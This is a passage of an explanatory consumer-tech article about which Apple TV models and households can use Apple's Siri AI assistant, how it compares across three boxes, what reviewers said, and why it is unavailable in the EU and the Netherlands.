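The Hungarian site iTouch.hu gives the iPhone 15 Pro or later as an example of an eligible device. This matches Apple's June list, which also includes several iPads. The word "device" on the support page could also cover a Mac, but the setup rule mentions only iPhones and iPads, so a household with an eligible Mac but no eligible iPhone or iPad would apparently not qualify.

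The home owner rule could exclude some families even when one member has an eligible phone. Suppose the home owner, who set up the home, has an iPhone 14 and their partner has an iPhone 17. Only the partner's phone can run Siri AI, so under the rule as written, the television would keep the old assistant. The home owner could get around this by buying a newer phone or an eligible iPad, or perhaps the partner could set up a new home in the app.

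#### Whether the new box works alone

The support page's requirement covers the second generation "or later", which includes the 2026 box, and the setup rule has no exception for it. The new box is therefore a poor choice for a household that wants Siri AI but has only Android phones, despite its A19 and 8 GB of memory.

It is less certain whether Siri AI still works on the new box after setup when the only iPhone leaves the house. Apple's release links the phone to personal requests, so the box may be able to answer a general question without it, either on its own chip or through Apple's servers. But the support page requires a nearby device and doesn't limit that requirement to personal requests. Someone with the new box could check by turning off every other eligible device in the home and asking Siri where a series was filmed.

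Apple probably requires the iPhone partly for access to personal data, since Adorno describes a request about a friend's message as going through the iPhone first and then back to the television with the full answer. Requiring a phone also gives Apple a way to tell whose data the assistant may use in a shared living room, one of the problems eWeek raised in August. The Apple Watch has a similar requirement, and it was natural to assume that the phone made up for the watch's weak chip. That cannot be the whole explanation for Apple TV if the rule also covers the A19 box, whose chip is two generations newer than the A17 Pro in the iPhone 15 Pro.

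Adorno said the phone was required for everything, but he quoted Apple's sentence about personal context, which does not support that claim. The setup rule supports it, so his advice was sound.

### The three boxes compared

| | 2nd generation (2021) | 3rd generation (2022) | 4th generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A12 | A15 | A19 |
| Memory | No figure | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Siri AI | Beta, with tvOS 27.2.1 | Beta, with tvOS 27.2.1 | Beta, from launch |
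| Nearby device needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the wording of the support page |
| Hands-free Siri through the box | No | No | Yes |
| US price | Discontinued | $199 from June 2026 | $299 |

The memory figures come from Adorno, who does not give one for the 2021 box.

For someone who already owns a 2021 or 2022 box, the free update is the obvious first step. They can find out whether Siri AI is useful on a television before spending $299 on a box that can also respond from across the room. Someone without an Apple TV has fewer options because, as Velasco pointed out, retailers no longer had the older models readily available by mid-November. A used 2022 box would be the cheaper way to get the assistant. The 2017 Apple TV 4K and the Apple TV HD are not worth buying for this purpose, since neither can run tvOS 27.

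### What reviewers thought

Early reviewers of the new box objected mainly to its price. AppleInsider's *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* (2026), published the day before the launch, described a "fancy personalized AI assistant" and a price that is "hard to justify". TechRadar's *I reviewed the new Apple TV 4K (4th Gen)*, by a long-time fan of the product, was harsher about the assistant. Its full title says Siri AI is "very, very far from justifying this new high price".

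In *Why new Apple TV 4K is worth its hefty price*, Hardy (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, citing faster performance and better sound as well as Siri. In BGR's *Apple TV 4K (2026) Review*, Jewiss (2026) called the new model a modest upgrade. He still considered it the best dedicated streaming device, but "a harder sell" for people who already have an Apple TV.

Jewiss's view is the most useful for owners of older boxes, and the November update strengthens it. These owners can have Siri AI for free, so it is a reason to pay $299 only if they want to use it hands-free or it works noticeably better on the new hardware. Hardy's other two reasons, speed and sound, do not depend on Siri.

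Tsai quotes a first impression of the software from the journalist Steven Aquino, who liked its high-contrast design, with white text on black, and found it easy to read on his 77-inch OLED television. That is an advantage for people with poor eyesight, but the quoted remark does not cover how often Siri AI is right or which Apple TV Aquino was using.

None of these verdicts shows whether Siri AI is slower on an A12 than on an A19. AppleInsider's review came out before the older boxes had the public update, so it could not have compared them on the released software. A good test would put the same questions to all three boxes on the same network, with the same iPhone nearby, and record how long each took and how many answers were correct. It should include general questions, personal requests and commands inside apps, because Apple may process these in different places. The three boxes should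 perform about equally well if the phone or Apple's servers do nearly all the processing, but the 2021 model should be the slowest if the box does a substantial part of it.

### Eight countries, and none in the European Union

At launch, Siri AI on Apple TV works only in English and only in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, the UK and the US, according to the footnote Christoffel quotes. Apple took pre-orders for the new box in the US and 29 other countries, by Voorhees's count, so people in at least 22 countries could order a box whose main new feature was not available there.

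The October list includes no European Union countries. In June, Apple said it could not ship Siri AI in the EU with the release of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms. That statement covered only the phone and tablet launch, but the list shows that Apple did not offer the assistant to EU customers on Apple TV either.

The June restriction carrying over to Apple TV is a likelier explanation than language alone. Ireland, an EU country, is missing from the list even though most people there speak English, which Apple already supported. The setup rule would extend the restriction to Apple TV even if the law had no direct effect on tvOS, because Apple TV needs an iPhone or iPad with Siri AI turned on, and Apple was holding the assistant back from those devices in the EU.

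A 2021 or 2022 Apple TV is technically able to offer Siri AI, but under the terms Apple published in October, Siri AI is not available on it in the Netherlands. Changing the language to English or buying the new box does not meet the country requirement. A Dutch owner who upgraded would get the faster chip and the microphones, but not Siri AI.

For that to change, Apple would have to add the Netherlands to its list for Apple TV, and either offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads there or drop the requirement for such a device. Support for Dutch could come later, since Apple could launch in English first, as it did in India and South Africa, where many people speak other languages at home. Until Siri AI launches there, Dutch owners have no reason to replace a working box to get it.

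### HomePod

Existing HomePods did not get Siri AI in November, although a five-year-old Apple TV could run it by the middle of the month. The HomePod software 27.2.1 that Apple released alongside the Apple TV update does not turn on the assistant, according to iMagazine's *Aktualizacja tvOS i HomePod OS 27.2.1* (2026). The new HomePod mini 2, which Apple had announced only a month earlier, did not have Siri AI yet either, according to Levytam's *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1* (2026).
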